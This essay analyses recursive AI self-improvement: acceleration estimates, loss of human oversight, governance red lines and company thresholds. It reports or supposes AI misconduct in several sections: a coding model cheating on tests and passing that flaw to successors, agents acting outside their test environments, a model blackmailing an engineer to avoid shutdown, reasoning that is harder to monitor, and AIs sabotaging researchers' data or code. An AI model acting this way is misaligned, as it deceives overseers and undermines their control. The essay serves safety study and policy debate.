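| Research uplift | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 3 times | 0.45 | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8 times | 0.84 | 6.4 times |
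| 12 times | 1.01 | Keeps accelerating |

Cotra's estimate also fits. Her tenfold uplift applies only to labour. If labour has half the weight in research, total research effort rises about 3.2 times, which is close to the second row, with an eventual pace of nearly 2 times.

A loop with about half the strength it needs to sustain itself should therefore double the pace of progress. However, METR measured only the first year of the acceleration. If progress is still speeding up towards its eventual pace, the loop must be stronger than the table implies.

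The finding that the loop falls short is also fragile. Cunningham and colleagues combined a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8, and they had almost no direct evidence on how capability affects research. If efficiency were improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research would be about 1.6, and the requirement would fall from 15% to just under 10%, very close to the observed 9%.

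The gain per point has also been rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, while the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had hardly any effect on their work. Equal increases in the loop's strength also have a growing effect on the pace. In the table, raising the strength from 0.28 to 0.56 adds 0.9 to the eventual pace, and raising it by the same amount again adds more than 4. A company could therefore go from a modest speed-up to a very large one after only a few more improvements in how useful its models are for research.

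## Why faster self-improvement could mean losing control

If AI research sped up that sharply, much of the work that keeps AI safe would probably speed up less. Ord lists this gap first among the dangers of RSI, which he expects to accelerate the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Technical safety research could fall behind, and so could deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to understand and respond.

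Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law about a new kind of AI system. If AI progress becomes ten times faster, the law will arrive after what would once have been twenty years of progress, and the systems it describes may be long obsolete. AI can't shorten every such delay. Anthropic points out, for example, that more intelligence can't bring an election forward.

The size of the gap depends on the field. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The order of discoveries matters too, since a model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

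They are more hopeful about computer security, where AI can work on attack and defence at the same speed. But part of defence is slow even there. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that the main problem for defenders is now patching them fast enough.

### Losing the ability to check

People inside AI companies may also stop understanding the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

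These are only anecdotes, and a good manager can understand a project without doing the work, though managers have usually learned the trade first. If AI does all the junior work, fewer people will gain the experience they need to notice a subtle mistake in a training run.

AI systems could check one another instead, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Recent models have also become harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

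Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. His team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Both changes make sense if dangerous systems may arrive soon, though even six months could be too long if progress sped up sharply.

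### How a flaw can pass to a successor

People building a new model can look for the last one's faults and try not to repeat them, but if the last model helps to build the new one, its faults can affect the data, the grading and the tests. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

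Suppose a coding model cheats on 1% of its tasks by writing programs that pass the tests without doing the job. Its developer has it write practice problems for its successor and grade the answers. The model accepts the sort of shortcut it would have taken itself, so training rewards the successor for cheating. Suppose also that this doubles the rate of cheating each generation, and that people then find and remove some of it before the next generation begins.

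| Share of cheating that people remove each time | Rate after 5 generations | Rate after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 5.4% | 29% |

The flaw slowly disappears at 60%, but at 30% it spreads through more than a quarter of the model's work, even though people still catch some of it every time. A company could move from the first row to the last just by spending less time on inspection. Faster development would encourage companies to inspect less, and ten generations would pass sooner.

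The doubling is an assumption, and real flaws might disappear on their own if they make a model worse at its job. Flaws that look like success to whoever is grading are the most likely to remain.

The models in this example pass things on unintentionally. Ord also considers a deliberate version, in which a single unaligned AI corrupts every AI that comes after it. That AI would need lasting aims of its own and the skill to hide what it was doing.

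Keeping people in charge of the last stage of training might not prevent either version. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training at the end could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had learned from earlier. This is evidence that early training data affects how later alignment training works, which matters if AI systems write that data. The researchers chose the documents openly and used the method to make models behave better, so their result isn't evidence that a model would tamper with the data.

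### Larger jumps and larger leads

Companies also learn from failures that do limited harm. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their intended environments during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving its models to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company published a list of changes about a month after its first report. Ord worries that faster progress would make each new model so much more capable than the last that society would never see the intermediate systems whose mistakes it could learn from.

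The table shows how the jumps grow if algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year. The last column compares a leading company with a rival four months behind. Four months was roughly the gap between the best closed models and the best openly available ones in May 2026.

| Pace of progress | Gain between models released six months apart | Lead over a rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
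| Twice as fast | 3 times | 2.1 times |
| Ten times as fast | 243 times | 39 times |

A company working ten times as fast would have to test and release a new model every 18 days to keep the jumps between models as small as they are at the normal pace. It could do so, but competition and the cost of testing would discourage it.

Ord expects RSI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because of the gap shown in the last column. The rival is still only four months behind, but the leader can now run 39 times as many AI workers on the same chips. A country with that advantage would not automatically win a war. Still, Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberattacks, and its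 rivals might expect this and strike first.

A small group inside a country could also benefit. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. As governments automate more of their work, anyone trying to seize power would need the cooperation of fewer people. For example, a general who could use obedient software in place of thousands of soldiers would no longer risk those soldiers refusing to take part.

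A perfectly obedient AI could create this danger too, not just the misaligned AI of premise 6, because it would give its owners enormous power. If they made their rule permanent, most of humanity would lose its say over the future, which is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

Leads can also disappear when rivals copy ideas, employees move between companies, or the leader's progress slows and gives others time to catch up. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that some new abilities may help defenders more than attackers. But these forces would have to work very quickly to close the gap in the table's last row before the leader could use it.

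### Could safety research keep up?

AI could also do safety research, so the people and systems that check each new model might speed up along with those that build it. Anthropic's weak-supervision project, in which agents easily outperformed two researchers, supports this possibility. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also supports it.

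Researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known kinds of failure to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An agent worked on one failure at a time. It searched earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores on safety benchmarks and tried again. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, since training a model to refuse every request would make it safe but also useless.

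The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and theirs did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent that had merely learned to game its benchmarks would probably have failed these checks.

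But the researchers chose failures that were already easy to measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks can count some common failures. A model can pass every existing test and still have a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

| Safety task | How researchers can check the result | What they might miss |
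|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | Failures nobody has described |
| Supervising a model more capable than its supervisor | Practice problems with known answers | Mistakes on problems nobody can solve |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't report | Mostly human judgement | Convincing but false explanations |
| Predicting how a model will behave with new powers | Simulations | Behaviour that appears only when the powers are real |

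The first task is well suited to automation, and the last two are not. Chen and his co-authors cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like the last two, because people may fail to notice their errors and then rely on the result. An AI researcher that speeds up training code can check its success by timing the code, but one that tries to make a superhuman system trustworthy has no comparable test. The safety work most relevant to preventing catastrophe may therefore speed up least.

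Much depends on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to new situations, and Anthropic's findings from 2026 are mixed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why*, including some in which a model might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's post about the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, while every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

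Anthropic's method matters more than the score. Training a model directly on cases like the test improved its test results but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas, which look quite different from the test cases, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped. Kutasov and colleagues' work therefore gives some hope that a model can learn principles that apply beyond its training examples.

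Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because some kinds of training carry over to some new situations, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which. That is a serious problem if the next situation involves a system far more capable than any they have tested.

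In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Automated safety research will probably help a lot with the failures of today's models, but there is much less evidence that it will work on failures that appear only in models too capable for people to judge. Even after an excellent safety result, people need time to decide what to do about it.

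### Would an AI build a successor it couldn't align?

If alignment is that hard, an AI system might have its own reason to avoid creating a more capable one. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that people's usual reasons for fearing advanced AI apply equally to an AI considering improving itself. The new system might have different goals, compete for the same resources and be too capable to stop. Salib's argument assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals and wanted to protect them, not that they feel fear.

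In his main example, a company trains an AI to make paper clips. The AI earns its rewards by bending metal, and ends up pursuing bending for its own sake. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same reward system. The successor discovers that casting clips from molten metal is more efficient, and ends up pursuing casting instead. The company gets more paper clips, but the successor is a disaster for the first AI's goal because it uses up metal that could have been bent.

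The first AI can't solve this by copying its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret any better than people can. Making exact copies of itself might not work either. If its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy would try to maximise the metal bent by that copy, and would compete with the original.

Salib thinks AI systems will be able to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves or align a successor. He reasons that most people can follow the argument, but very few can do frontier AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore understand the risk before it could remove it, and should refuse to improve itself further. Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems got their way. A few such systems might cooperate to hold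 human researchers back by corrupting their data or putting bugs in their code.

He acknowledges that this could fail in several ways. People might keep improving AI regardless of the systems' goals, and competition between companies or countries would push them to. They could also use AI tools that are unaware of their own goals and so have no reason to object.

Developments since 2024 fit those exceptions better than Salib's prediction. Claude does much of the work on later versions of Claude because people assign it that work, and METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up. This suggests that waiting for AI systems to refuse to improve themselves would be a poor safety plan, though it doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction concerns systems that can improve themselves and have a say in whether to do so.

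The prospect of being replaced may also weaken a system's incentive to stop progress. Salib notes that companies stop running old models when they have better ones. A system that expects people to replace it anyway would have to compare a successor it helped to shape with one it had no influence over, and it might well prefer the first. If a system did stop progress by secretly sabotaging its developers, the delay might be useful, but people would already have lost control of that system.

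Salib's reasoning weakens one of the earlier dangers. If an AI can't reliably give its goals to a successor, it will have a harder time corrupting every later system for its own purposes. The cheating coding model doesn't need that ability, because it passes on its flaw without trying to. Anthropic raises the possibility of a more hopeful kind of refusal, in which models are wise enough to halt development if they can't make their successors safe, but those models would already have to be well aligned.

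### Institutions that don't speed up

Some critics accept that AI may automate much of AI research but doubt that the rest of the world would change as quickly. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world.

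Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Their example is medicine, where superintelligence might find promising drugs in days but clinical trials would still take years. They want to reform such institutions, and ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing.

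The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of a technology lags far behind its invention, largely because organisations are careful about safety.

Kapoor and his co-authors also doubt that RSI is as close as many benchmarks suggest. Most benchmarks test tasks where success is easy to verify, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

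Slow institutions are a strong reason to doubt that a century of medical or economic progress will arrive in a few years, but they offer less protection against losing control of AI. A hospital can decline to buy an AI system, but a cyberattack or an agent's escape from its test environment doesn't need anyone's approval. AI companies also use their new models internally before releasing them, so the research loop can speed up without waiting for customers or regulators. An institution that takes years to adopt a technology may also take just as long to respond to its dangers.

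Kapoor and his colleagues call for a wide range of protections rather than relying on institutional delay alone. They describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected of these. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) also favours preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. So people who disagree about how fast the world will change can still agree that nobody should run this process in secret.

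### Catastrophe without an explosion

Other researchers think AI could end in catastrophe even if it never improves itself explosively. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that the change would probably be gradual, meaning that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Even this gradual case implies growth of about 19% a year over those four years, several times faster than today.

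Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways this could still go wrong. In the first, society gets better at achieving whatever it can measure. Police reduce reported crime, companies raise profits on paper and news services persuade people, while actual safety, control over resources and understanding get worse. As AI systems take over more decisions, people become less able to work out what has gone wrong or to change course.

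In the second story, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. They cause little trouble until a crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster, makes many of them fail at once. By then, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Both stories could happen without RSI, but they require AI systems capable enough to run large parts of society.

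Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the slow version further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, with a scenario that involves no coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers shape what companies produce by spending their wages on what they want.

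If AI replaces most human labour, companies no longer have to pay workers, who then have less money to influence what gets produced. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens and needs fewer of them as soldiers and officials. AI systems may also produce much of the culture that shapes what people believe and how they vote. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to competitors that hand control to AI.

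The losses reinforce each other. Voters might try to protect their jobs through new laws, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay fairly rich but no longer decide much, and a worse one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Aligning each AI system with its builder's wishes would not be enough to prevent either outcome, since a company's obedient AI can still help the company replace people.

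Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but almost no resistance that would slow it down. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed how society used them. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. The expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society whether or not superintelligence arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

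Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. That seems plausible for a while, but Jedlička is right that millions of people losing their incomes would be unlikely to stay quiet. This makes it less likely that people would lose power gradually and without conflict, though a violent struggle over AI would bring its own dangers.

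The speed of self-improvement matters even in the gradual scenarios, because resistance takes time. If AI replaced most workers over thirty years, people could strike, form parties and vote in several elections while their labour and taxes still gave them bargaining power. If it took three years, many would lose that power before the next election.

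## Where the red line is drawn and whether it can hold

Scientists, AI companies and policy groups have all tried to decide in advance how far self-improving AI may go, and Anthropic may already have crossed the line it set for itself. These lines differ in what they measure, what should happen if a developer crosses them, and who decides whether that has happened.

### What the lines measure

The best-known red line comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that AI systems should never do certain things, including improve themselves without permission. Field and colleagues quote a short version of this red line, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also quote a fuller version, which they put to some of their interviewees,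 that no system should "be able to" do so without "explicit human approval and assistance".

The extra words change what the line forbids. The shorter version would let a company build a system capable of improving itself, as long as people approved each improvement. Under the fuller version, building a system that could improve itself alone would be a violation. Neither version specifies a test for self-improvement, a penalty, or an authority to judge whether a system has crossed the line.

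AI companies have more specific thresholds, but they set these themselves. Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026, and according to Cotra, its threshold is met when two conditions hold. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the faster pace is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

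The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise from either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

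The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. The first is reached when AI progress is about twice as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024. The second is reached when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Line | What counts as crossing it | What should follow | Who decides |
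|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Self-improvement without human approval | No set consequence | Nobody named |
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | A published case about the risk, but no automatic pause | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a skilled assistant for every researcher | Stronger security | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research | A halt to further development until suitable safeguards exist | OpenAI |
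| Google DeepMind | Progress about twice as fast, or full automation of a team's work | Stronger security and a safety review before wide use, including inside Google | Google |

Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, and it is also the hardest to reach. If AI had tripled a company's pace, the company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but it could still be well short of OpenAI's.

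The choice of baseline matters almost as much as the multiple. Suppose a company's rate of progress was 1 from 2020 to 2023 and 1.5 in 2024, and is 2.4 today. Its average for 2020 to 2024 was 1.1, so it is now progressing 2.2 times as fast and has crossed a line drawn at twice that average. But compared with its fastest earlier year, it is progressing only 1.6 times as fast and has not crossed a line drawn at twice that rate.

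The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is working on a different kind of line. It wants to find thresholds that developers and governments can act on, and to settle who should monitor a system and whom they should alert. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the project and announces a partnership with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations of a system need stronger safeguards.

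A line based on configuration would depend on how people set up a system, for example whether it can change its own training without anyone checking. An inspector could find that out without estimating how fast the whole company is progressing. On the page for its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the institute reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what that should be.

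### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's new threshold and rates the risk from automated research as low. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company was noticeably less sure of this than before. One reason was that its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

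The private version of the document put the speed-up at just under two, and Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Less than three months later, Anthropic warned prospective investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its conclusions the same week. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Cotra wrote that the company had crossed it, based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy.

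These readings differ less than they seem to. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes a threshold of exactly two, so this measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it. A company that expects to reach twice the old pace also meets the first condition before it gets there, which favours Cotra's reading.

The second condition can be read in two ways. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. If AI only has to be the main cause, Anthropic meets the condition once overall progress doubles. If AI has to double the pace by itself, overall progress would need to be 2.25 times as fast, because AI's 80% share of the 1.25 increase would then equal 1, the original pace. The public wording, as Cotra reports it, seems to fit the looser reading better.

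The consequences of the possible crossing matter more than its exact date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing that automating AI research is its core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also found that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The threshold therefore works as a warning, not as a red line that developers must not pass. It has led to published estimates, an outside investigation and a public argument about the figures, which is more than most companies have offered.

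Google DeepMind has reported no crossing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither of the two thresholds as reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report a crossing before the end of 2027. This forecast covers only what the company will announce, which could differ from what happens internally.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

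Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees about red lines. They found seven of the interviewees through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other danger from AI worse. The researchers were divided over whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw problems with them.

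Company researchers were less sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the academics. Most saw a clear path to automated AI research, and all reported regular discussions of it at work. More of the academics expected serious obstacles. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Academics weren't the only ones with doubts about red lines. Field and colleagues quote seven people on the merits of red lines, all of whom worked at frontier companies, used to work at one, or worked at nonprofits, and most of them had doubts. So people can take the danger seriously and still think a fixed limit is the wrong tool, although researchers at AI companies also have a commercial reason to dislike limits.

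The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept them. Only one person identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the interviewees into categories for the charts, including the chart on red lines. The interviews also took place just before the acceleration that METR measured.

### Gradual change, loose wording and hidden systems

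One interviewee from a frontier company objected that people talk about self-improvement as if someone will one day get it working, when it is already happening gradually. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, similarly reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models: people direct the experiments and AI systems run them. Scribner adds that the danger would come from combining recursive self-improvement with a lack of human control, not from reaching it in itself.

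A gradual process can still have a limit. Driving ability declines smoothly with each drink, but the law still sets a limit, because a somewhat arbitrary one that police can enforce is more useful than a perfect one that they can't. A breath test takes a minute, though, while METR published its judgement of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. If progress became ten times as fast, 16 weeks would be enough for roughly three years of progress at the normal pace. A red line for AI therefore has to be set well below the point of danger, to leave time for the measurement.

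If a line is drawn early and crossing it does little harm, critics will have a good argument against the next limit as well. Another company researcher told Field and colleagues that the world might reach a threshold such as automated AI research and find that it was "just like not that big of a deal". Anthropic's case gives this concern some support, since the company may have crossed its line while the catastrophic risk was still low. But an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so this is a reason to call the early line a warning and to decide what the later, stricter line will be.

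Loose wording is a more practical difficulty. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so with no further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several with some success. The resulting model was very weak because the system had so little computing power. A ban on AI that builds and improves AI would cover this harmless session, along with AlphaEvolve and most of the coding that Claude does at Anthropic.

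Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Suppose Claude writes training code, a person approves it, and Anthropic trains a model with entirely new weights. It isn't obvious that anything has improved *itself*. A company could use that ambiguity to argue that a rule about self-improvement never applied to it.

Precise wording solves this problem, but a forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people are worried about. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can pass the benchmark without being able to do research, or fail it despite having that ability.

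Grading the rules may help more than searching for one perfect sentence. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, sets out five levels:

| What the AI system does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation from other systems, and logs |
| Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources, and outside tests |
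| Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development, and joint international evaluation of every experiment |

A coding assistant would fall on the first level and AlphaEvolve on the second, so neither would face a ban. The hard cases are at the higher levels. In August, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision. That is less than the "most" required for the fourth level, but the share had been 1% in March. At that rate, a company could move up a level before a regulator finished processing its licence.

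The objection I find hardest to answer with better wording is that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies.

Whatever the threshold, someone has to know when a company reaches it. *When AI Builds AI*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which is patchy. Existing data may not be enough to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

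METR's access was unusual but still limited, even apart from the redactions. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The acceleration is clearest in the unreleased models, so a regulator who tested only products on sale could miss it.

### Approval, reporting and speed limits

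Critics of red lines have several alternatives, and each runs into at least one of the same difficulties.

The Beijing statement and the scheme in Huxiu both include *human approval*. Under the Huxiu scheme, people would have to approve every major change before a company uses it, and no single system could propose a change, make it and judge the result. This would break the loop at a definite point, and logs could show whether it had happened.

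But human approval is useful only if reviewers can reject changes for good reasons. Conitzer compares the problem to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled someone "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system's advice about a more capable one. A company also needs enough reviewers. If AI systems propose 1,000 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check, it needs about 21 people working full-time. Ten times as many changes would require about 210, while the company's rivals might employ none.

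*Mandatory reporting* had wider support among the people Field and colleagues interviewed. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often unprompted. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does and how they use their unreleased models. This would avoid choosing a number years in advance and would supply the measurements any later limit depends on.

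There is some evidence that outside inspection can work across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own organisations for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November investigation of Anthropic examined the company's research in much more depth but was much more heavily redacted, which suggests that companies will be least open about the figures that matter most for RSI. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for those figures.

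Reporting doesn't stop anything, however. A government that receives an alarming report still needs the power to act and a plan for doing so.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responds to their letter with 23 policy recommendations.

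A government could limit the pace by capping the chips or electricity a company uses for automated research. The cap would have to be strict. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experimental compute count equally, halving either the number of AI researchers or the chips for experiments would slow software progress by only 29%, while halving both would slow it by 50%. A company could also get round a fixed cap over time, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

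*Capability limits* are the newest proposal. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next fragment of text a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower score.

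Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly, and nobody has to work out whether people or AI caused the improvement. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That is a serious problem for a red line on self-improvement, because a company could stop at the permitted perplexity and then use post-training to make the model a much better researcher. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so at least two leading companies are discussing a shared measure.

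### Conitzer's game

Any limit that binds one company gives its rivals an opportunity. Conitzer heard people at an AI safety event in October 2026 call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others there disagreed, so he worked out when the description is accurate.

In his game, each of two players decides whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to each player. If both start, the damage to each may add up to 2*r*, as when two companies each risk a separate accident. Or it may stay at *r*, as when RSI is either safe for everyone or fatal for everyone, so a second attempt adds no risk. The table shows one player's payoff.

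| Damage (*r*) | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, adding up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4, adding up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2, adding up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2, not adding up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

In the first row, both players should start, and both gain. The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, getting 1/4 instead of 0 if the other holds back and −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the other starts, but if both start, each loses 1/2. In the third row, starting harms a player whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement to hold back. When damage adds up, the dilemma exists only if *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

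Conitzer finds the last row closest to an argument people actually make, that someone else will do it anyway. Each player does best to hold back if the other does, but if the other starts, the danger is already there and they might as well start too and get the benefit. He compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if alone, but if one does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks people could reach this bad outcome through habit, because they had always lit small candles before large ones came along.

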